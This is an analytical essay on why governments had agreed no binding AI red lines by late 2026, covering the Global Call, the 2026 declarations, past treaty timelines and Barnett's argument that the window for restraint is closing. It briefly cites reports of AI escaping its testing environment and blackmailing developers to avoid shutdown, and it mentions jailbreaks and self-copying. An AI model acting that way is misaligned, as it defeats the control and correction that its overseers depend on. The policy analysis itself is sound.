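# Why there was no binding international agreement on AI red lines by 2026

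## What was asked for, and what governments had agreed by December 2026

An AI red line is a prohibition on a stated use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that applies regardless of any benefit from breaking it. On 22 September 2025, at the United Nations in New York, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments had signed several declarations about advanced AI and extended one set of talks about weapons, but had concluded no treaty containing red lines. Explanations range from rivalry between the United States and China to a lack of time, and most of them depend on what the campaign wanted and how far governments got.

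### Uses and behaviours

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which organised the campaign, describe red lines in *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Regulators normally weigh a product's harms against its benefits and allow it once the safeguards look good enough, but a red line applies regardless of benefits or safeguards.

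Use red lines limit what people may do with AI, whatever the software is capable of. Examples are bans on mass surveillance and on leaving a nuclear launch decision to a machine. Behaviour red lines concern what an AI system itself does or is able to do, such as copying itself without human permission or giving detailed help with building a biological weapon. The duty to comply with these falls mainly on the developer, who has to build the system so that it refuses even when a user instructs it otherwise or tries a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get round the safeguards.

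*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a post on the OECD's AI policy site that accompanied the campaign, argues that developers should have to prove before release that their systems comply with red lines on AI behaviour, much as nuclear plant operators must show a very low probability of failure before starting a plant. Fines imposed afterwards do little good if loss of control is irreversible.

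The same subject can fall under both headings. On impersonation, for example, a use ban would forbid anyone to direct an AI system to impersonate a person, and a behaviour ban would forbid the system ever to claim to be human. The difference matters for diplomacy because use bans resemble much of older arms-control and human-rights law, in which states promise to refrain from something and to police their own citizens. Behaviour bans look more like a safety standard for a product made by a handful of companies in a few countries.

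### What makes an agreement binding

A declaration, a pledge or a "call" states an intention, and a government that goes back on it faces at most political consequences. A binding agreement is a treaty, or a protocol that supplements an earlier treaty, and it creates legal duties for the states that join it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for treaties, a written agreement that states conclude under international law is a treaty whatever its title. A treaty can be binding without inspectors or penalties, and a voluntary pledge can include audits.

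Reaching a binding agreement takes a series of steps. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went through them unusually fast and is a convenient example.

1. Agenda item. Some states bring a subject before an international forum, which discusses it. A UN working group on nuclear disarmament met in Geneva during 2016 and recommended negotiations.
2. Negotiating mandate. States formally decide to start drafting a treaty, with a stated purpose and a deadline. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a negotiating conference in 2017.
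3. Text. Delegations draft and bargain. The conference met between March and July 2017.
4. Adoption. The conference fixes the final wording, which as yet binds nobody. On 7 July 2017 the vote was 122 to 1, with one abstention.
5. Signature. A government signals that it means to join, and from then on it must not undermine the treaty's purpose. Signing opened in September 2017.
6. Ratification. Each state gives its final consent, in many countries after a vote in parliament.
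7. Entry into force. The duties begin once enough states have ratified. This treaty required 50 ratifications and took effect in January 2021.

No state with nuclear weapons joined, so the treaty places no duty on any of them.

The second step matters most for AI, because without a mandate there is no draft to adopt. How hard that step is depends on the forum. The General Assembly can decide by vote. States discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 (CCW). The CCW works by consensus, so a decision fails if any participating state objects.

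### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call in a speech at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week. Three non-profit groups had organised it: The Future Society, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). The first signatories included ten Nobel laureates and more than 50 organisations. By mid-2026 the campaign had signatures from over 300 prominent individuals, including 11 former heads of state or ministers, and from over 90 organisations.

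The signatories include Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, also signed, as did Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic. The Chinese AI company Z.ai is among the organisations listed. But the individuals signed for themselves, and the call did not commit any government to act.

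The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is four short paragraphs long. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, unemployment and a loss of human control, and urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. It says the red lines should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

The campaign's text does not specify which red lines should be set. On their website, the organisers give ten examples, six about uses of AI and four about its behaviours, but they say the campaign endorses none in particular and that scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions together. Leaving the red lines open probably helped to gather signatures, since people who disagree about what to ban could sign the same text. It also meant that governments had no draft to accept or refuse.

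The legal form is just as open, since the "international agreement" in the call could mean a treaty or something weaker. The post on the OECD's site uses the phrase "international political agreement", and in diplomatic usage a political agreement normally has no legal force. It is hard to see how a text without legal force could support the enforcement demanded, which in the organisers' own sketch includes a treaty, national authorities that license advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

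The campaign's timetable removes some of the tension. The organisers suggested that India's AI summit in February 2026 could endorse a first set of red lines and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July could refine them. They hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a ministerial statement launching negotiations for a binding treaty. Success in 2026 therefore meant reaching roughly the second of the seven steps above, with a treaty coming into force in later years.

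Below, "agreement" on its own means a binding agreement, and a mandate to negotiate one is the lower standard. This is stricter than the call's wording requires, but the choice matters less than it might seem because the main declarations of 2026 contained no prohibitions either.

In its first months, the campaign mostly worked to get red lines onto the agenda. By its own account, it engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within half a year. Almost a year after the launch, Volker Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the demand in his opening statement to the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He said the need for AI governance was widely acknowledged and asked, "But where is the action?" He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched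 off, as "AI that is too powerful". At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

Türk addressed a smaller group than the Global Call had. Few states have leading AI companies or help make the chips and other inputs, and an agreement among them would not need the whole UN membership. However, he proposed no forum, legal instrument or deadline, and a High Commissioner has no power to start a negotiation. He said he would write to the AI companies himself. In the same speech, he joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August.

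### What existed by early December 2026

On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the Global Call launched, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a call for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they asked for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

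Days later AI executives signed an accord at the White House (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). Three more texts followed in November. The first was the Paris Call, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government supported it (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The second text came from the CCW conference in Geneva (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The third was the closing document of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

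The table sets these beside the older texts on which the campaign hoped to build.

| Date | Item | Who joined | Does it bind? | Does it prohibit anything? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | All 193 member states | No | Calls for bans on social scoring and mass surveillance | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
| 2023 | G7 Hiroshima AI Process | G7 governments | No | Asks organisations not to build or deploy systems that, for example, facilitate terrorism | OECD site post |
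| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement and company commitments | 27 countries and the EU; 20 technology organisations | No | No; promises risk thresholds | OECD site post |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | The European Union | Yes, as EU law | Yes: public social scoring, subliminal manipulation and some biometric uses | OECD site post |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature) | First signatories included the EU, the UK and the US | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | No fixed list | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
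| November 2024 | US–China understanding on nuclear weapons | The US and China | No | Affirms that humans, not AI, decide on nuclear use | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly | No | No; advice and discussion | Türk |
| 22 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 countries and the European Commission | No | No; asks for mandatory testing | Stanciuc |
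| September 2026 | White House accord | AI and technology companies | "Morally" only | No; companies police themselves | Euronews |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Nine governments and nine companies in the Dutch text | No | No; evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Government of the Netherlands |
| 21 November 2026 | CCW decision on autonomous weapons | States at the CCW conference | No binding limits on weapons | No; talks continue to 2028 | Los Angeles Times |
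| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued by the summit | No | No; urges investment in AI capacity | Xinhua |

The organisers of the Global Call cite several of these as proof that red lines already exist, with some justification. All 193 UNESCO members accepted wording against mass surveillance. The United States and China, which agree on little else about AI, both hold that a machine should not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But neither text creates a legal duty to comply. States may find it easier to name a forbidden use when they are not legally bound to avoid it.

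The two binding items fall short in other ways. The AI Act contains prohibitions backed by penalties, but it is EU law and places no duty on governments elsewhere. Although the Council of Europe convention is a full treaty, it has no common list of banned uses, and each party assesses for itself whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

The Seoul thresholds are conditional, whereas a red line forbids something outright. Ministers agreed to identify levels of risk that frontier systems should not cross without effective mitigation, and companies promised to define risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A developer with good enough safeguards could therefore proceed. The Paris Call commits developers to mechanisms for shutting models down, but it also does not name anything that a model must never do.

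Autonomous weapons were the area where governments came closest to a mandate to negotiate. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations, but the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, which leaves open whether the result will be binding. Even a strong treaty on these weapons would have covered only one use of AI.

As of early December 2026, no binding international text set red lines for AI, and there was no mandate to negotiate one for general-purpose systems. At the close of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on member states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX, which suggests that they had not yet decided to negotiate one. Xinhua reported that he wanted the framework within a year. A risk management framework is also looser than a list of prohibitions.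 A G20 summit in Miami was still to come in December.

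## How to explain an agreement that did not happen

Explaining why a treaty does not exist mostly means working from a list of obstacles, because there is no drafting conference or vote to study. For AI red lines the list is long: the United States and China are rivals, AI companies have money at stake, the prohibitions may be hard to define or to check, and the campaign allowed governments only fifteen months. Each obstacle seems enough to explain the outcome by itself, so it is easy to choose a favourite and find evidence for it.

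A consensus rule shows why it is hard to explain a failed agreement. If two states object to a proposal in the CCW, where one objection is enough to defeat it, either objection fully explains the failure. Yet the proposal would still have failed if only one of them had dropped its objection.

### Research on missing treaties

Political scientists use the word "nonregime" for an international problem on which states have made no agreement. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complained that their field had studied almost only successes and therefore had no control group. For example, scholars had argued that networks of scientific experts were critical to making environmental treaties, but such networks were also active on coral reefs, for which no treaty exists.

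Some missing agreements, such as a treaty on street litter, need no explanation because there was little reason to expect them. Dimitrov and colleagues treat an absence as a puzzle only if all states could gain from an agreement and at least one other condition favours it, such as pressure from civil society or the backing of the most powerful state. They also look for an established policy in at least three countries, since without one there is little reason to expect an international policy.

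AI red lines mostly meet these conditions. The Global Call supplied the pressure, and the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI in 27 countries, but it is disputed whether every major power would gain from a treaty. Because the Act bans uses rather than behaviours, the lack of a treaty on AI behaviours is less surprising by this standard than the lack of one on uses.

The 2007 article describes six nonregimes, two from each of three fields.

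| Subject | What governments had done by 2007 | Main obstacle, according to Dimitrov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition policy | Set up a network of national authorities that issues non-binding advice | US and EU enforcement systems differ, and neither side wants to change its own |
| Information privacy | Agreed a US–EU "Safe Harbor" arrangement in 2000, which many US firms did not follow | US and European traditions of protecting privacy differ |
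| Forests | Talked since 1990 without agreeing on a convention | Little reliable knowledge of harm across borders, among many other obstacles |
| Coral reefs | Formed an informal partnership, but never opened negotiations | Little reliable knowledge of harm across borders |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Made parallel US and Soviet pledges in 1991, without verification | Cheating would be dangerous, and the states that want a treaty have little leverage |
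| Small arms | Adopted a non-binding programme in 2001 that covers only the illicit trade | Arms exports serve industry and foreign policy |

No single obstacle explains all six cases, but the two cases within each field resemble each other. Domestic politics is the main obstacle in the economic cases, gaps in scientific knowledge in the environmental cases, and the structure of the states' incentives in the weapons cases. Dimitrov and colleagues call these observations preliminary and allow that the pattern may be a coincidence, which is easy to believe with only two cases per field.

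The most instructive comparison is between forests and coral reefs. Brazil and the United States led a coalition against a forest treaty, logging and farming interests stood to lose from it, and countries with large forests would have carried most of the burden. A researcher who studied only forests could blame any of these obstacles for the lack of a treaty. Nearly all of them were absent for coral reefs. No interest group opposed protection, and tourism and pharmaceutical companies had reasons to support it. The United States, Japan, France and Australia led and helped pay for international work on reefs, but governments still did not begin negotiating a treaty.

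Both cases lacked good evidence that damage in one country harms others. In *Science and international environmental policy*, Dimitrov (2006) compared them with ozone depletion and acid rain, on which states did reach agreements. This comparison is more convincing than a list of obstacles because it tests a factor shared by two otherwise different failures against successes. But four cases leave room for other explanations, and better science might not have been enough for forests, since the countries with the most trees would still have had the most to give up.

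The forest talks also show that diplomatic activity can be a poor sign of progress. According to *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov, 2005), when the talks deadlocked, governments created the United Nations Forum on Forests and deliberately gave it no decision-making powers. Opponents of a treaty wanted a forum that could not interfere with their national policies. Treaty supporters such as Canada and France also preferred a fruitless forum, according to Dimitrov and colleagues, because its failure would show the need for a convention. The forum met again in May 2026, and its forest instrument is not legally binding, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026).

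In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, Dimitrov (2019) drew on 21 rounds of negotiations he attended over ten years. He found the same design elsewhere, such as in the UN Commission on Sustainable Development. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI may turn out differently. We cannot tell from its existence alone whether governments are preparing for a treaty or avoiding one.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

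"Why are there no binding AI red lines?" can mean at least three things.

The question can be about why there was no treaty by a particular date, the end of 2026. A shortage of time could then be the whole explanation, even if every government wanted a treaty.

The question of why there was no agreement can also mean why states had not given anyone a mandate to negotiate one. Lack of time explains this less well, because a mandate only commits states to begin talks, and so does disagreement about a treaty's details, because states normally bargain over those later. Such disagreement still matters, because a government that expects to dislike the result has a reason to prevent talks from starting.

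The question can also mean why a treaty is unlikely at any date. The answer then has to be an obstacle that will last. Anyone who asks this also assumes that a treaty is unlikely, which the events of 2025 and 2026 alone cannot establish.

Dimitrov and colleagues make a related distinction between problems on which states have made no serious effort, talks that have stalled, and talks that states have abandoned. An effort counts as serious only if governments have started negotiating, or at least preparing to, so publicly suggesting that a treaty would be desirable is not enough. Talks on autonomous weapons have stalled, while red lines for general-purpose AI had barely moved beyond the first category by early December 2026. Explaining the weapons case therefore requires identifying what divided the delegations, while explaining the general-purpose AI case requires identifying why no delegations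 had met to draft anything.

### Sufficient, necessary, blocking and delaying causes

An obstacle is sufficient for failure if it would have prevented agreement no matter how favourable everything else was. It is necessary for failure if states would have agreed without it. In the CCW example, each objection is sufficient and neither is necessary. A common mistake in explaining a missing treaty is to show, at best, that an obstacle was sufficient and then conclude that removing it would have produced a treaty. That does not follow if there was a second sufficient obstacle.

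It would be a similar mistake to assume that a condition necessary for a treaty is enough to produce one. Dimitrov and colleagues point out that every treaty will meet a necessary condition, but so will some of the failures, because they may have lacked something else. For instance, if treaties need public pressure, a campaign can generate plenty of it and still get no treaty.

Most obstacles lower the chance of an agreement, some by a little and some by a lot, but are neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it.

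Obstacles also differ in how long they last. A blocking cause prevents agreement for as long as it is present, and nothing in the negotiations weakens it, whereas a delaying cause eventually gives way. Dimitrov and colleagues sketch a simple model of delay in which domestic resistance, say to international control of a country's nuclear facilities, is too strong to overcome at once but weakens with every round of talks. If the resistance takes *k* rounds to wear down, the model predicts a treaty in round *k* + 1 and none before. An observer who stops watching after round *k* has seen only failure, as if the obstacle were permanent. The observer can tell a delaying cause from a blocking one only by looking for movement between rounds, such as concessions or a shrinking group of objectors.

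The wait for an agreement can be so long that calling it a "delay" means little. The League of Nations published a report on restrictive business practices in 1927. The planners of the post-war trade system then tried to include common competition rules, but the US Congress rejected their charter. The European Union and the United States revived the subject in the early 1990s, but by 2007, eighty years after the League's report, there was still no treaty.

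Obstacles to an agreement can also grow over time. In 1991 Soviet officials were preparing to put tactical nuclear weapons on the agenda for disarmament talks with the United States. President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral reductions first, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with reductions of his own instead of pursuing a negotiated agreement. By the time states without nuclear weapons pressed for stricter controls in 2000 and 2002, Russian military planners had become more interested in using tactical weapons for new missions, so a treaty that might have been possible in 1991 had probably become harder to reach.

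### What makes a factor decisive

The decisive factor is the obstacle whose removal, with all else unchanged, would have raised the chance of agreement the most. The following example illustrates this definition with invented numbers, not estimates for AI.

Suppose an agreement has to clear five independent hurdles. It has a chance of 0.9 of clearing each of the first three, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the fifth. The chance of clearing them all is the product:

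0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.036, or about 3.6%.

Removing a hurdle means setting the chance of clearing it to 1. Without the fifth hurdle, the chance of agreement rises to about 36%. Without the fourth it is about 7%, and without one of the 0.9 hurdles about 4%. The fifth hurdle is clearly decisive in the sense that removing it raises the chance of agreement the most, but even then agreement is more likely to fail than to succeed.

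An agreement can be unlikely without any single factor being decisive. If there are five independent hurdles, each with a 0.5 chance of being cleared, the chance of agreement is about 3.1%, nearly the same as in the previous example. Removing any one hurdle doubles the chance to about 6%, so none stands out. We cannot tell from the failure to agree alone which of the two situations occurred.

The results change again when hurdles depend on each other, as political obstacles usually do. Suppose that, with the original five hurdles, any agreement that clears the fifth also clears the fourth, perhaps because two governments that trusted each other enough to negotiate would also agree on inspections. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. Removing the fourth hurdle adds nothing, although it doubled the chance when the hurdles were independent. Removing the fifth still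 raises the chance to about 36%.

Now suppose that an agreement has a 0.1 chance of clearing the fourth hurdle and the same chance of clearing the fifth, but that the two hurdles have a common cause, so it clears both or neither. The overall chance is again about 7%. Removing either hurdle alone leaves it at 7%, but removing their common cause, and so both hurdles, raises it to about 73%. Someone who examined the two hurdles separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

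Removing one obstacle can also change the size of another. Suppose the fifth hurdle in the original example is the open opposition of one state, and a second state shares its view but has not needed to say so. Once the first state gives way, the second has to object for itself, and the chance of clearing the fourth hurdle falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The chance of agreement is then about 7% instead of 36%. If the first state's change of mind instead persuades others and raises the fourth hurdle's figure to 0.9, the chance of agreement is about 66%.

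"All else unchanged" therefore means that we imagine no other change at the outset but still count the consequences of the one we made. Dimitrov and colleagues recommend a similar approach, the minimal-rewrite rule, under which anyone who imagines a different history should alter as few established facts as possible.

### Three tests

Nobody can measure such chances for AI red lines, but the evidence can support a rough ranking of the obstacles. Three questions, applied to each explanation below, help to produce that ranking.

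An obstacle that mattered should have left traces in the record, such as votes, refusals to sign, deleted paragraphs or instructions to delegates, so one test of an explanation is to look for them. Governments' actions are stronger evidence than the reasons they gave. In the forest talks, for example, the US delegation presented the new forum as a success while proposing to delete key passages on finance, targets and monitoring. This test works less well for general-purpose AI than for autonomous weapons, because states that never have to vote on a mandate can keep their objections to themselves. A factor missing from the public record may still have mattered, but the case for it is mostly inference.

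If states have concluded other treaties despite the same obstacle, that obstacle is not enough by itself to prevent agreement. The comparison has to cover what was agreed, however. For example, states adopted the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 over the opposition of the nuclear powers, but the treaty does not bind those powers. An obstacle that other negotiators overcame may also still have been decisive for AI, if it was larger there or combined with others.

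Another question is what would have blocked agreement next if the factor had been absent. Asking it guards against the error in the CCW example, where each objection looks decisive when considered alone. This is also the hardest question to answer, because it concerns events that did not happen, and the answers become less reliable the further the imagined world is from the real one. It is fairly safe to imagine that a campaign had started two years earlier, but if the United States and China had trusted each other, so much else would have been different that hardly any of the other obstacles could be assumed to stay the same.

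## Whether there was enough time

Past negotiations only partly support the simplest explanation for the missing agreement, which is that fifteen months is too short to make a treaty. Governments had no draft when the Global Call set its deadline, and delegations need time to write one, consult their capitals and bargain. All seven of the treaties below that went through UN bodies took at least three years from the first proposal. But groups of willing states have finished a text within fifteen months of receiving a mandate, and much of the delay in the slow cases had little to do with drafting.

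### How long other treaties took

The length of a negotiation depends heavily on where one starts counting. In this table, the count starts when a government or intergovernmental body first took a formal step towards a treaty on the subject and ends when states adopted the text, before signature and ratification.

| Treaty | First formal step | Mandate | Adoption | Years to mandate | Years from mandate to adoption |
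| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | No separate decision | December 1971 | 3.4 in total | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1984 | September 1992 | 12 | 8 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1954 | August 1993 | September 1996 | 39 | 3.1 |
| Tobacco convention | 1996 | May 1999 | May 2003 | 3 | 4.0 |
| High-seas biodiversity treaty | November 2004 | June 2015 | June 2023 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
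| UN cybercrime convention | Unclear | December 2019 | December 2024 | Unclear | 5.0 |
| WHO pandemic agreement | After the outbreak of COVID-19 | December 2021 | May 2025 | Under 2 | 3.4 |
| Landmine treaty | – | October 1996 | September 1997 | – | 0.9 |
| Cluster-munition treaty | – | February 2007 | May 2008 | – | 1.3 |

Groups of willing governments made the last two outside the UN's forums, so the launch of each process stands in for a mandate.

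Some of the other start dates are open to argument. In March 1980 the Committee on Disarmament (1980), the Geneva body that dealt with chemical weapons, set up a working group, but only to define the issues for a later negotiation. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, evidently counts from then when it says the talks took twelve years. The table uses 1984. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says the group received a mandate that year to work out the convention itself. For the high seas, the United Nations gives two possible dates: 2015, when the General Assembly decided to develop a binding instrument, and December 2017, when it convened the negotiating conference.

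The cybercrime treaty has no clear starting date because states had argued about a global convention for years before 2019. The wait for a mandate to negotiate the pandemic agreement must have been short, since IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* records that governments set up the negotiating body in response to COVID-19.

The six UN treaties with a separate mandate took a median of 4.5 years from mandate to adoption, with a range of about 3 to 8. The median is the same with the alternative dates for the chemical weapons and high seas treaties. The wait for a mandate varied much more, from under 2 years to 39. The median wait was 10.6 years across the five treaties with usable dates, or 8 with the alternative dates. For all seven UN treaties, the median time from start to finish is at least seven years, and possibly much more, depending on the start date used for the cybercrime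 treaty. These figures are rough because there are so few treaties.

On this record, a UN treaty on AI red lines by the end of 2026 would have been extraordinarily fast. The cybercrime committee did not hold its organisational session until May 2021, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. That was more than sixteen months after the committee received its mandate, partly because of the pandemic.

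Some treaties have been negotiated in fifteen months or less. The cluster-munition treaty took almost exactly fifteen months from launch to adoption, the landmine treaty took less, and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017 took under seven months from its mandate. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of all three. The governments that did take part had also settled what they wanted to ban before those months began, while governments interested in AI red lines had not.

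### Where the years went

Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a legal ban on nuclear testing in 1954, but talks in the following decade produced only the partial ban of 1963, according to CTBTO's *Happy Birthday CTBT*. The Geneva conference created a body to work on a full ban in 1982, then disagreed for years about its mandate, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. After states agreed on a mandate, which the United Nations dates to August 1993, they took about three years to negotiate the text. India then refused to join a consensus on it. Australia took the same draft to the General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote and did so nineteen days later.

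The chemical weapons talks stalled over mandatory on-site inspections, which Western states demanded and the Soviet bloc rejected throughout the 1970s. According to UNIDIR, the talks moved quickly in 1987, after Moscow changed its position. Delegations agreed on the text in 1992. *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker, 2022), an account by a former British arms-control official, partly credits the end of the Cold War for the agreement.

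The biological weapons treaty is the best evidence that drafting can be quick. Britain submitted a working paper on microbiological warfare on 6 August 1968 (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). It wanted to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which the Soviet bloc opposed until March 1971. The two superpowers tabled identical drafts on 5 August, and the committee finished on 28 September (UNODA), about six months after the Soviet bloc dropped its opposition.

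Britain's approach suggests that states can save time by starting with the part of a problem on which they are closest to agreement, but the rest may then be delayed. Many states feared that an early deal on biological weapons would not lead to one on chemical weapons, and the chemical weapons deal took another twenty years.

The long waits in the table mostly reflect political disagreements, so also treating them as a shortage of time would count the same obstacle twice. Extra years would have helped governments agree on AI red lines only if they had used the time to resolve their disagreements.

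Some of the delay, however, was spent on real work. The World Health Assembly had never used its treaty-making power before the tobacco convention, and the health officials who made up most delegations had no experience of such talks. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describes an unusual "pre-negotiation" phase that let them learn the process. But the first four negotiating sessions still produced a text with almost no agreed provisions, and only a draft from the chairman rescued the talks. AI is also new to most foreign ministries, so they would probably need a similar period to learn.

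Governments had two chances to order negotiations on AI red lines, because two annual sessions of the General Assembly opened during the campaign's fifteen months. They did not do so at either session. They may have wanted more preparation first, as they did with tobacco, but they could have passed a resolution creating a preparatory group.

### Negotiations that never produced a treaty

The table has a serious bias because it includes only adopted treaties, nine in all. Leaving out negotiations that failed or are still going on makes diplomacy look faster and more successful than it is.

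The biological weapons convention, for example, still has no system of inspections, 32 years after its members set up a group to negotiate one in September 1994 (UNODA). The talks stopped in August 2001. Later attempts to restart them also failed, according to *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol* (Mathews, 2022).

If we add that case to the seven UN treaties, along with the forest convention that states have discussed since 1990 and the autonomous weapons talks that began in 2014, the median time from start to finish rises from at least seven years to at least fifteen. The exact figure means little because I picked the three additions by hand, but any reasonable set of failures would raise the median.

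Judging negotiations by whether a treaty was adopted can also overstate their success. The test ban is still not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia. The pandemic agreement cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. In 2026 the negotiators asked for more time, possibly until May 2027, according to WHO.

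### When AI diplomacy began

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014. If AI diplomacy began then, it had lasted twelve years by December 2026, slightly longer than the median wait for a mandate in the table and about as long as the wait for chemical weapons. By that count, the absence of a treaty would not be unusual, but it would be hard to blame on a lack of time. The governments involved were not in much of a hurry either. The conference in November gave itself until 2028, and the United States had proposed a five-year timetable.

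The other obvious starting point is November 2023, when Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park. That leaves three years, about as long as the tobacco convention took to get from the first formal step to a mandate, and less than any of the seven UN treaties took in total. Counting from the summit, the lack of a treaty is what one would expect, and even the lack of a mandate is unremarkable.

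Bletchley is an early date to count from, because the summit produced a declaration and did not propose a treaty. Under the rule used in the table, the count for general-purpose AI had barely begun. The step closest to a formal start was the call by 21 countries on 22 September 2026, which asked UN members to consider a new body rather than a list of prohibitions.

The date from which to count the time available for negotiation depends on the red line. For a ban on autonomous weapons it is 2014, so lack of time is a poor explanation for the missing treaty. It is a much better explanation for red lines on AI behaviour, where 2014 is too early a starting date because governments could hardly have negotiated about frontier models that did not yet exist.

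A campaign begun in September 2023 would have had a little over three years. Two of the five treaties with usable dates, the tobacco convention and the pandemic agreement, had a mandate by that stage. The chance for AI would be lower than two in five, because the sample leaves out campaigns that failed and the pandemic agreement followed a global disaster. My guess is that two more years would have made a mandate somewhat more likely and a finished treaty only slightly more likely.

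### Whether AI allows for a normal pace

Supporters of a treaty can accept all of this and still argue that the normal pace of negotiation may be too slow for AI. People died because tobacco negotiations were slow, but cigarettes changed little in that time. AI may change so much during negotiations that a treaty would come too late to work.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI in the future would still be able to. He assumes an international agreement that forbids training runs above a set amount of computing power. Under it, states would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check each other's compliance.

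A limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need large, visible clusters of chips to train, and better algorithms are steadily reducing that need. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, it would fall by a factor of about 4 in fifteen months and about 140 in 4.5 years, the median time from mandate to adoption. Nobody knows whether these rates will hold, but if they do, a limit that seemed strict at the start of negotiations could be far too loose by the end. Lowering it would mean monitoring many more sites, including smaller ones.

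The other irreversible step is creating a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. A leading open model takes up about a terabyte, so it is easy to copy. There is no known way for a state to prove that it has deleted every copy, whereas inspectors can watch chemical weapons being destroyed.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models. He rates six as difficult, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them, and four as reversible. Three of those four are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept verification, and a lack of enforcement.

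If he is right, political resistance could fade after a few more years of talks, as it did over chemical weapons, and leave governments willing to accept a limit that no longer works. A cause that only delayed an agreement would then have prevented an effective one.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though, and Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return. His paper therefore supports acting early, but it does not show how much ability to restrain AI governments lost between September 2025 and December 2026. Some of the tools for restraint also improve with time. The chip-monitoring methods his scheme depends on are still largely prototypes, and a treaty signed today would have to rely on cruder ones, such as inspectors confirming that chips are switched off. The overall ability to restrain AI shrinks only if governments lose options faster than these tools improve,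 which he does not measure. I think he is probably right that it shrinks, because better monitoring cannot recall a model that has already spread.

Treaties can also allow for technical change. Walker credits the chemical weapons negotiators with a definition that covers toxic chemicals nobody had yet discovered, so new agents did not make the convention obsolete. Red lines that describe a forbidden use or behaviour could last in the same way, even if the technical limits used to enforce them needed frequent revision.

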